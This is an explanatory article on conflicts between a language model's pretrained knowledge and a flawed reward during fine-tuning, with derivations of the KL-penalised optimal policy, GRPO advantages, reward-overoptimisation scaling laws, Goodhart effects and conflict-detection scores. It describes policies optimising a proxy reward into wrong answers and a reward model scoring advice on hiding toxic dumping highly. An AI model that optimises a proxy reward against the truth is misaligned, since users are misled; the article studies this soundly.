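# When a language model's knowledge and its reward signal disagree during fine-tuning

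## What is a conflict between a model's knowledge and its reward?

Developers make a chatbot by first training a large language model to predict text, which teaches it many facts. They later adjust the model with a reward, a number that scores each response, so that high-scoring responses become more common. This reward can conflict with the facts the model learned earlier.

Suppose that, before any reward training, a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with Canberra 80% of the time and Sydney 20% of the time. Suppose the reward is 1 for Sydney and 0 for Canberra, perhaps because the people whose judgements shaped it were thinking of the largest city. Training then pushes the model towards Sydney, even though Canberra is correct. Afterwards, the model might have the fact wrong, still hold the correct fact but answer Sydney anyway, or be much the same as before.

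The base model is the model before reward training, and its probabilities over possible responses are the prior. The model being trained is the policy, which can be treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The score is a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality the designers want. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "proxy-policy conflict" for cases where a response earns a high reward but has a very low probability under the base model, or the reverse. The Australian case is a mild conflict by that standard.

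### What pretraining leaves in a model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. It learns facts because they help it predict that text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had the full training that follows pretraining, gives Bush and his dates in office and stops.

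Lambert describes an "elicitation view", in which later training mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has. He expects this to hold only for light training recipes. DeepSeek-R1, which popularized large-scale reward training for reasoning, used about 147,000 GPU-hours for that stage and 2.8 million for pretraining, and reward training's share has grown since. If reward training only selects among things the model can already do, a wrong reward in the Canberra example should change the model's answer but leave its knowledge of the fact intact. If reward training writes substantially new content into the weights, the model could lose that knowledge.

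The prior also reflects uncertainty in the training text. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) could check this exactly in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, because they wrote the whole training corpus. It consists of 9 million text-puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but a few locks have changed and need another tool, such as a hammer. For a lock that changes 5% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a 21% chance that it has changed after one failed try with the key and a 57% chance after two. Small models trained from scratch on these games gave the hammer probabilities of 22% and 56%. Nobody can run the same check on a commercial model, but an 80/20 split between Canberra and Sydney is roughly what to expect from text in which a minority of writers call Sydney the capital.

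Sometimes a model doesn't know the relevant fact, so a reward can't conflict with its knowledge. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on plain completions about capitals, athletes, authors, companies and official languages. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters got no book authors right. Rewarding such a model for naming the wrong author could teach it an error, but couldn't override any knowledge.

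### How a reward changes the probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before any training with a reward. Developers collect questions with good answers and continue next-token training on them, so that the model learns to answer a question instead of merely continuing the text. Many studies, including that of Liu and colleagues, use the resulting model as their base model.

Reward training then runs in a loop. The policy generates responses to a prompt, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the rest less likely. Nobody has to supply a correct response, but the reward can act only on responses the policy produces.

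In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, which developers train on pairs of responses after a person has marked the better one. The usual formula, from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, turns the scores $r$ of two responses to a prompt $x$ into the probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

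Reward model training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the comparisons. If raters pick Sydney over Canberra 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when Sydney scores about 1 point more, since $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. This is one way to get the reward in the running example. Only the gap affects the loss, so scores of 101 and 100 would do as well. A bare majority of 51% would produce a gap of only 0.04. The formula has no term for truth, so a perfectly fitted reward model gives a wrong answer a larger advantage the more often raters prefer it. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons of any single pair, so their score for Sydney would come largely from patterns in other questions, which adds further errors.

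Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, an automatic check that returns 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups verifiers into checkers that compare a final answer with a reference, checkers that execute the response (for example, by running a program against its tests), and language models that act as judges. Verifiers can also reject correct responses (false negatives) or reward wrong ones (false positives). For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Some errors come from the key itself. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong. An answer key that lists Sydney would give the same rewards as the running example.

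Developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the base model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far apart their probabilities are. A small $\beta$ leaves the reward with strong pressure, and the ideal policy under this objective multiplies each prior probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward divided by $\beta$. Many recipes for training reasoning drop the penalty altogether, as Lambert notes.

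Two algorithms do most of the updating. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates how much better a response did than expected, its advantage, with the help of a second network, and it limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. It draws a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

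$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy answers the Australian question four times, with Canberra, Canberra, Canberra and Sydney. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, divides by the group size when calculating the standard deviation, which gives 0.433 here. Sydney's advantage is then 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each Canberra's is −0.58, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. Dividing by the group size minus one would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a modified policy loss, lists the choice of divisor among the things that affect the estimate. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the standard deviation and gets 0.75 and −0.25. In every version, all tokens in a response have the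 same advantage, so any reasoning that led to Sydney is reinforced along with the answer.

If all four attempts had been Canberra, every reward and advantage would have been 0, and the reward would not have changed the model. This happens in 41% of groups of four with an 80/20 prior ($0.8^4$) and in 96% with a 99/1 prior. The reward therefore has few chances to change a confident base model, whether it is the reward or the model that is wrong.

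### What counts as a belief

Whether training changed a model's belief depends on what one measures, and the candidates can come apart.

A response probability is the probability of one exact string of text, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. An answer probability is the total probability of all the strings that give the same answer, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The 80% in the running example is an answer probability. Suppose it is split evenly among ten wordings, at 8% each, while Sydney's 20% is all on the string "Sydney". The most likely response is then wrong, even though the right answer is four times as likely overall. Someone who scored only the most likely string would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know the capital of Australia.

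A model's knowledge can also be measured from its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations and predicts whether an answer is correct. They then sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models, using about 1,700 factual questions. They defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs (one correct answer, one incorrect) in which the correct answer gets the higher score. By this measure, the probe outperformed every score based on output probabilities, including one obtained by asking the model whether the answer was true. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never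 produced it in 1,000 attempts.

That is good evidence that a model can contain correct information that doesn't appear in its answers, but weaker evidence about what the model believes. Gekhman and colleagues fitted the probe to about 2,000 labelled questions, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use when it answers. All three models had also already gone through instruction training, so the experiment can't show whether the gap arose during pretraining or later.

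Reward training makes answer probabilities in particular harder to use as evidence of what a model believes. In the chest-and-key games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the models' probabilities closely matched the ideal belief before reward training. Afterwards, the probability of switching to the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failed key and rose from 56% to 77% after two. The best action in each situation became more likely, but the probabilities no longer matched the ideal belief. The researchers attribute this to the reward training, which rewards good choices rather than calibrated beliefs. Similarly, a policy that answers Sydney 99% of the time may be no surer that Sydney is correct than it was before training, and may only have learned to give the rewarded answer.

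### Who is wrong, and what can follow

A conflict does not come labelled with the side that has made the mistake. With the same question about Australia, the possibilities look like this:

| Case | Likeliest answer of the base model | Answer with the higher reward | If the reward prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, reward wrong | Canberra | Sydney | An error replaces a correct answer |
| Model wrong, reward right | Sydney | Canberra | A correct answer replaces an error |
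| Both wrong, differently | Sydney | Melbourne | One error replaces another |
| Both wrong, alike | Sydney | Sydney | The error becomes more frequent |

Liu and colleagues divide conflicts into two kinds. In "complementary knowledge", the reward supplies something the base model lacks. In "shared ignorance", either or both are deficient, so the Canberra case would count even though only the reward is deficient there. Their examples come from safety training. In one, the response gave practical advice on how to conceal the dumping of toxic chemicals. The reward model, whose training data included no examples of environmental harm, scored it 3.91, higher than the 3.48 it gave a response that urged a violent person to find other ways of handling anger. The base model had given the dumping advice a low probability, but they point out that this may have been for reasons unrelated to harm, so a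 model can be right in a conflict without having any relevant knowledge.

They also argue that agreement carries little risk because a strong base model is generally trustworthy. That seems too generous, since the model's knowledge and its reward agree in the bottom row of the table, yet training makes the error worse.

When reward training does run against a correct belief, the possible results differ in where the change shows up:

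| Result | Answer to the trained question | Answers to related questions | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief changes | Sydney | Fit Sydney | Favours Sydney |
| Only the stated answer changes | Sydney | Fit Canberra | Favours Canberra |
| Neither changes | Canberra | Fit Canberra | Favours Canberra |

The model earns a reward of 1 whether its belief has changed or only its answer, so telling the two apart requires tests outside the training loop. These tests are imperfect. A model might learn that Sydney is the capital and still place the parliament in Canberra because it learned the two facts separately. The probe and the related questions can also give conflicting results. Neither the belief nor the answer changes when $\beta$ is large, when the policy rarely produces Sydney, or when training stops early.

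### The better-known conflict, between memory and prompt

Most research on "knowledge conflicts" concerns text that the model reads. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024), a survey, calls what the weights hold "parametric knowledge" and sorts conflicts into context-memory (the prompt contradicts the weights), inter-context (documents in the prompt contradict each other) and intra-memory (the weights hold inconsistent information). In a typical context-memory test, Fouilhé and colleagues begin the prompt by stating that the capital of Poland is London, then ask for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to answer Warsaw more often. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that the same contradicting passage can help or harm, depending on whether the task calls for the passage or for the model's own knowledge.

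A reward can reinforce a false answer without the policy ever reading a false claim. The policy already answers "Sydney" one time in five, and an update that rewards this answer makes it more frequent. The change stays in the weights after the reward is switched off, whereas the false statement about Poland affects the model only while it is in the prompt. The most similar kind of conflict is intra-memory conflict, which *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces mainly to contradictions in the training data. The policy's 80/20 split between answers may well be an example, in which case the reward favours one side of an existing contradiction.

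Later training also changes how models respond to false prompts, but the direction differs between model families. In the comparison by Fouilhé and colleagues, the post-trained Qwen3 models gave the memorised answer less often than their base versions, by 12.7 percentage points on average, while the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 gave it more often, by 20.9 points. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than post-training did in either family. For Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence that begins "Of course" changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 points, even though the false statement was the same. Researchers who test a model before and after reward training with only one wording could therefore mistake a wording effect of that size for a lost belief.

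## How does fine-tuning combine the two when they disagree?

When training includes a KL penalty, we can derive a formula for the best possible policy. Real training only approximates that policy, but the formula shows how β sets the balance between the model's knowledge and the reward signal.

### Deriving the best policy

For a single prompt, left out of the notation, the penalised objective written out in full is

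$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}.$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The expression in the denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, fixes that:

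$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$Z$ is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Under this formula, responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. If the base model gives Canberra fifteen times the probability of Melbourne and both score 0, Canberra is still fifteen times as likely as Melbourne in the best policy, however common Sydney has become. A response with zero probability in the base model stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models give every string some probability, but training can reward a response only after the policy produces it.

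### What happens to Canberra

$Z$ cancels when one compares two answers. Taking logarithms gives a rule for the odds:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(\text{Sydney})}{\pi^*(\text{Canberra})} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{Sydney})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{Canberra})} + \frac{r(\text{Sydney}) - r(\text{Canberra})}{\beta}.$$

Fine-tuning adds the reward gap, divided by β, to the log-odds of the wrong answer. With a 20% prior, the odds of Sydney, the wrong answer, start at 0.25. A gap of 1 at β = 0.5 multiplies them by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which gives odds of 1.85 and a probability of 65%.

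| β | Factor on the odds | Sydney, from a 20% prior | Sydney, from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The more confident the base model is in Canberra, the lower β must be before fine-tuning makes Sydney equally likely. The two answers are equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the log of the prior odds on Canberra, which gives β = 0.72 for the 80/20 model and β = 0.22 for the 99/1 model. Because this threshold depends on the log of the odds, it falls slowly as the base model's confidence grows. Even if the base model gave Sydney one chance in a million, β = 0.07 would be low enough for Sydney to catch up.

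If the base model favoured Sydney and the reward favoured Canberra, the same numbers would describe a correction.

In practice, β can be very small. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for safety with PPO, trying values between 0.001 and 0.05. The run with the largest gain in reward used 0.02. At that setting, even a small preference has a large effect, and the gap of 0.04 from a 51% majority moves the ideal policy from 20% Sydney to 65%, since 0.04/0.02 is 2.

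The rule applies to whole answers only if every wording of an answer earns the same reward. Otherwise the best-scoring wording dominates at small β. Suppose Canberra scores 0 in every wording, while Sydney scores 0 in nine of ten equally likely wordings and 1 in the tenth. At β = 1, the probability of Sydney rises only from 20% to 23%, but at β = 0.1 it reaches 99.8%, nearly all of it in that one wording. A reward model that is right about Sydney on average can therefore still reverse the answer if it overrates a single wording.

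### Is the reward evidence?

The formula looks like Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that it is exactly Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. Their derivation sets β to 1 and keeps rewards at or below zero, so that $e^{r(y)}$ can be the probability that response $y$ counts as optimal. The best policy is then the base model's distribution conditioned on the response being optimal.

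This reading explains why the objective needs the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. They acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities, such as why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF.

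The subject of the evidence also matters. Korbak's (2024) thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes fine-tuning as conditioning a prior on "evidence about human preferences". That seems right, but the claim is narrower than it may sound because the evidence is about what people prefer. A policy that answers Sydney 65% of the time has combined what people tend to write with what raters tend to like.

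The same multiplication would be a sound update about geography only if the rater's reliability exactly matched the reward gap and β. Suppose that a model's 20% really is its credence in Sydney, and that a rater who picks the true capital 73% of the time picks Sydney. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on Sydney by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. A reward gap of 1 at β = 1 gives about the same factor, so moving from 20% to 40% would be reasonable.

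At β = 0.1, the factor is 2.7 to the tenth power. Ten such raters would justify that factor if they all chose Sydney and their mistakes were independent. At β = 0.02, it would take fifty. But raters who confuse the capital with the largest city all make the same mistake, so the fiftieth rater's choice adds almost no evidence to the first. The policy still moves towards Sydney if raters are right only half the time on questions like this, even though their choice then carries no information about the capital and the odds shouldn't move. It also moves towards Sydney if they are usually wrong, even though their choice of Sydney is then evidence for Canberra.

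Human labels probably don't justify large factors. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates of 68% and 72% between annotators in two RLHF studies, and of 77% and 63% between annotators and researchers. If the researchers were always right, a single label would justify a factor of between 1.7 and 3.3. These rates are for preferences between whole responses, so they are only weak evidence about factual accuracy.

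A good verifier can justify a much larger factor. If an answer checker is wrong once in a thousand cases, the appropriate factor is about 1,000, which a 0/1 reward produces at β = 0.14. So choosing β can be thought of as deciding how far to trust the reward. But developers usually set one β for a whole training run, even though the reward's reliability varies from question to question.

### Where training departs from the formula

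The derivation treats each prompt separately and allows the policy any distribution. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, and Korbak and colleagues note that it may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Sharing weights also means that rewarding an answer to one prompt can change the answers to others. If rewarding Sydney strengthens something like "name the largest city", the policy may become more likely to answer Toronto for Canada, even though nobody rewarded that answer. Shared weights can also protect a fact, since rewarding the correct answers Ottawa and Wellington may push the policy back towards Canberra.

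Training also stops well before the ideal policy, and it gains less reward than is possible for the same KL divergence from the base model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward that any policy could reach at a given divergence, using 10,000 samples per prompt from the base model. On their safety task, with divergences of up to about 9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural), the estimated limit was an average gain of 2.76. Best-of-n, which chooses the highest-scoring of up to 10,000 samples, gained 2.72. The best GRPO run gained 2.12 and the best PPO run 2.08. Both algorithms evidently changed the base model in ways that added little or no reward, so some of a trained model's departure from the prior may be unrelated to the reward.

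GRPO also changes the balance because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the reward gap. If every wording of an answer earns the same score, gaps of 1 and 0.04 give identical advantages, so a reward model that scores Sydney slightly higher has as much effect as one that scores it much higher. In practice, scores also vary with wording, which weakens the effect of a small gap. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so it preserves the difference between large and small gaps.

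In the many RLVR recipes without a penalty, β is in effect zero. Any policy that produces only top-scoring responses is then optimal, and the base model's knowledge matters only as a starting point, though that can still matter a lot in a run of limited length. For example, if a policy's only adjustable number is the log-odds of Sydney against Canberra, plain gradient ascent on the expected reward raises that number at a speed proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is Sydney's current probability. A policy that starts at 1% takes about 17 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 20%. If training ends before the policy that started at 1% reaches 50%, it still favors Canberra, but only because the run was too short.

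### When more optimisation makes things worse

If a reward is mostly right, some optimisation against it should help, but too much may do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of experiments they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised policies against the proxies and treated the gold model's scores as the true reward.

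The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, although the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method, the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues chose its form after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Above that number, more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation.

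Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the gold score level off sooner, much as early stopping would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits how far a policy optimizes a flawed reward but doesn't steer it towards the parts of the reward that are right.

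They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Larger models generally know more, so this suggests that knowing more doesn't make a model harder to mislead. The evidence is weak, though, because the gold score measures another model's preferences, not factual accuracy.

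Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of gold score:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

With noise distributed this way, some of the effort is wasted, but the gold score never declines. The score did decline, so either the noise must have had a different distribution or the proxy must have made errors that are not noise, such as reliably favouring Sydney.

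*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality, and the curve given above for reinforcement learning fitted these methods with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

How far is it safe to go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer for an idealised case. They assume that the true rewards of the responses are independent draws from one normal distribution, and that the trainer knows only the results of $M$ pairwise comparisons. With a KL budget of $K$, the largest possible gain then grows roughly as

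$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, the comparisons contain no more useful information, and a policy that moves further is likely to be following errors. Experiments tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-n selection, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, though plain $\log M$ did almost as well at 99.0%. In the idealised formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

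Reversing a fact takes little KL divergence by these standards. A complete switch to Sydney takes $\log(1/0.2)$, or 1.6 nats, from a 20% prior and 4.6 nats from a 1% prior. Best-of-1,000 selection uses 5.9 nats. If Sydney scores highest, this selection will return it almost every time even from a 1% prior, because a thousand samples nearly always include it. With 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is 12.6, so a KL limit that suits average quality leaves ample room for individual errors. Developers also usually track the KL divergence averaged over prompts, which rises by less than 0.005 nats if one prompt in a thousand switches with a divergence of 4.6 nats.

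### How well the penalty protects

The penalty has a more serious weakness when reward errors can be very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. If the errors in the base model's responses are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model.

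Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Rewards above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this to one in 100,000 gains at least 10 points of average reward, while its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.00015 nats. Switching the model's answer from Canberra to Sydney requires some ten thousand times as much divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility is light-tailed, such policies can do no better on true utility than the base model. Training would leave the model's knowledge almost untouched, since nearly all its probabilities are unchanged, but would not make the model more useful.

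The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the ideal policy's true utility grow without bound. They concede that independence seems to fail in practice. It fails completely in the Canberra example, because the error always favours the wrong answer.

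They tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required 13 nats for a gain of less than 0.03 points, so heavy tails don't seem to be an urgent problem for reward models like these. Heavy tails can't arise with a verifier that returns only 0 or 1, but the policy in the running example still goes wrong with that kind of reward.

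Another weakness is that the KL penalty holds the policy close to the base model, which imitates people and is often unsure what they would do. Ideally, developers would hold the policy close to someone they trust. An expert on Australia would essentially never name Sydney as the capital, so a penalty towards the expert would be large enough to rule that answer out. With the base model, which gives Sydney a 20% probability, the penalty is only 1.6 nats. The penalty therefore does little to discourage answers the base model is unsure about. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) sums up the penalty towards a Bayesian imitator as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do".

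That paper's alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which gives a low probability to anything the trusted person might never do. If the imitator is cautious enough, the penalty for departing from it is provably at least as strong as a penalty for departing from the trusted person's behaviour. However, the imitator's probabilities may sum to less than 1, and in the extreme case it gives every response a probability of zero, so no policy is close to it. The proposed system can ask a human for help when it is unsure, but it may therefore need human oversight indefinitely. The guarantee also assumes an idealised Bayesian learner, so it does not cover an ordinary pretrained network.

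The KL penalty also does not depend on how reliable each reward score is. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the models' scores for a single response typically had a standard deviation of about 2. The models agreed more on which of two responses was better, especially for reasoning, where the variance of the difference between the two responses' scores averaged 0.09, compared with 2.37 for chat.

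A toy experiment used three possible responses, with a very noisy score for the worst one. Optimising while ignoring the noise left the policy worse than its starting point 39% of the time. Accounting for the noise cut this to 0.15%. The paper's theory assumes small updates and errors that average out to zero, so it covers reward models that are unsure about Canberra, but not ten reward models that all confidently prefer Sydney.

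Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated how much an ideal policy loses by training on the proxy instead of the true reward. An error of size $N$ in a response's score multiplies its weight by $e^{N/\beta}$, so the same error does more damage as β falls. They also show that the change in any average, such as accuracy, equals its covariance under the base model with the weight $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and a related covariance appears in research on sycophancy. At β = 0.5, for example, accuracy on the Australian question falls from 80% to 35%. For bounded rewards, they prove that the loss is at most

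$$\frac{W}{\beta} \times \text{(standard deviation of the true reward)} \times \text{(root-mean-square error of the proxy)},$$

with both of these quantities measured on the base model's responses. $W$ is no larger than the inverse of the base model's smallest response probability, and no larger than $e^{2B/\beta}$ if all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$.

This bound is reassuring only when the proxy is very accurate. In a version of the Australian question with just two responses, the true reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney, and the proxy reverses them. At β = 1, the policy trained on the true reward would be right 92% of the time and the one trained on the proxy 60%, a loss of 0.32 in average true reward. The bound is 2, even though no loss could exceed 1. At β = 0.1, the actual loss is almost exactly 1 and the bound is 20. For real language models, whose individual responses have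 tiny probabilities, $W$ could be extremely large.

The same paper uses the bound to justify averaging several reward models. If separately trained models have no shared bias, so that their errors cancel on average, the loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave the case of shared bias to future work. Averaging therefore helps when some reward models favour Sydney by chance, but if all of them learned from raters who believe that Sydney is the capital, their average will favour it too.

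## Can the disagreement be measured, and does it show which side is wrong?

Averaging reward models and raising β both affect every prompt, even those where the reward is right. If developers could find the prompts where the base model and the reward disagree, they could ask people about those and leave the others alone. In a 2026 AAAI conference paper on proxy-policy conflicts, Liu and colleagues propose two scores for finding such prompts and a training procedure that uses them.

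The paper treats fine-tuning as knowledge integration, in which training merges what the base model and the reward model have each learned from part of the relevant data. In cases of complementary knowledge, the reward model has learned something the base model hasn't, as a weaker teacher sometimes has, and training should go ahead. With shared ignorance, training may build on a mistake, so a person should look at the responses first. The abstract describes shared ignorance as a lack of knowledge in both models, but the paper also uses the term when only one of them is deficient, as in the Canberra case. Ideally, a score would separate complementary knowledge from shared ignorance, since they call for opposite actions.

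### Two scores for a conflict

The Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) compares how much the reward model and the base model favour a response. Their raw numbers aren't comparable. In one of the paper's examples, a response that urges people to join an army has a reward of −3.69 and a log-probability of −288.25. Liu and colleagues therefore sample $N$ responses to the prompt and standardise both numbers, subtracting the mean $\mu$ over the samples and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

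$$\text{PACS}(x,y) = \left|\, \frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi} \,\right|$$

They reason that the optimal policy for a reward has log-probabilities that rise with that reward. This holds exactly only if the policy has no prior. With a KL penalty, the optimal log-probability also includes the base model's log-probability, so even a perfectly trained policy would disagree somewhat with its reward unless β, the penalty's weight, were small.

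The second score looks only at order. For each pair of responses, one checks whether the base model and the reward rank them the same way (concordant) or in opposite ways (discordant). With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, the score is

$$\text{K-T}(x) = \frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

Liu and colleagues' formula gives a correlation, although they call it the Kendall-Tau distance. It is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, so low values indicate conflict, whereas a distance would grow with disagreement.

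Suppose a model gives four responses, and the reward model prefers them in exactly the opposite order:

| Response | Log-probability | Standardised | Reward | Standardised | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | 1.34 | −1 | −1.34 | 2.68 |
| B | −42 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.89 |
| C | −44 | −0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| D | −46 | −1.34 | 2 | 1.34 | 2.68 |

The mean PACS is 1.79, and K-T is −1 because all six pairs are discordant. (The standard deviations here divide by four. Dividing by three would give a mean PACS of 1.55.)

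Mean PACS also has a simple relation to the ordinary correlation $\rho$ between the log-probabilities and the rewards. The squared difference between two standardised quantities averages $2(1-\rho)$, so

$$\text{mean PACS} \le \sqrt{2(1-\rho)},$$

which can never exceed 2. Two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would give about 1.13. The strictest threshold in the paper, 1.6, therefore excludes every prompt with a correlation above −0.28.

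### From scores to human feedback

The training procedure has the unwieldy name Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling (SHF-CAS). Each round goes as follows:

1. Sample $N$ responses to every training prompt from the policy.
2. Select the prompts whose K-T is below a threshold τ and whose mean PACS is above a threshold δ.
3. If these exceed the budget for human feedback, keep those with the highest mean PACS.
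4. Ask people to judge the selected responses, and train the reward model further on their judgements.
5. Train the policy on the whole dataset with the revised reward model.

The next round starts from the new policy and the new reward model. The procedure ends when no prompts qualify, the budget runs out, or it reaches a set number of rounds. Human judgements affect the policy only through the reward model.

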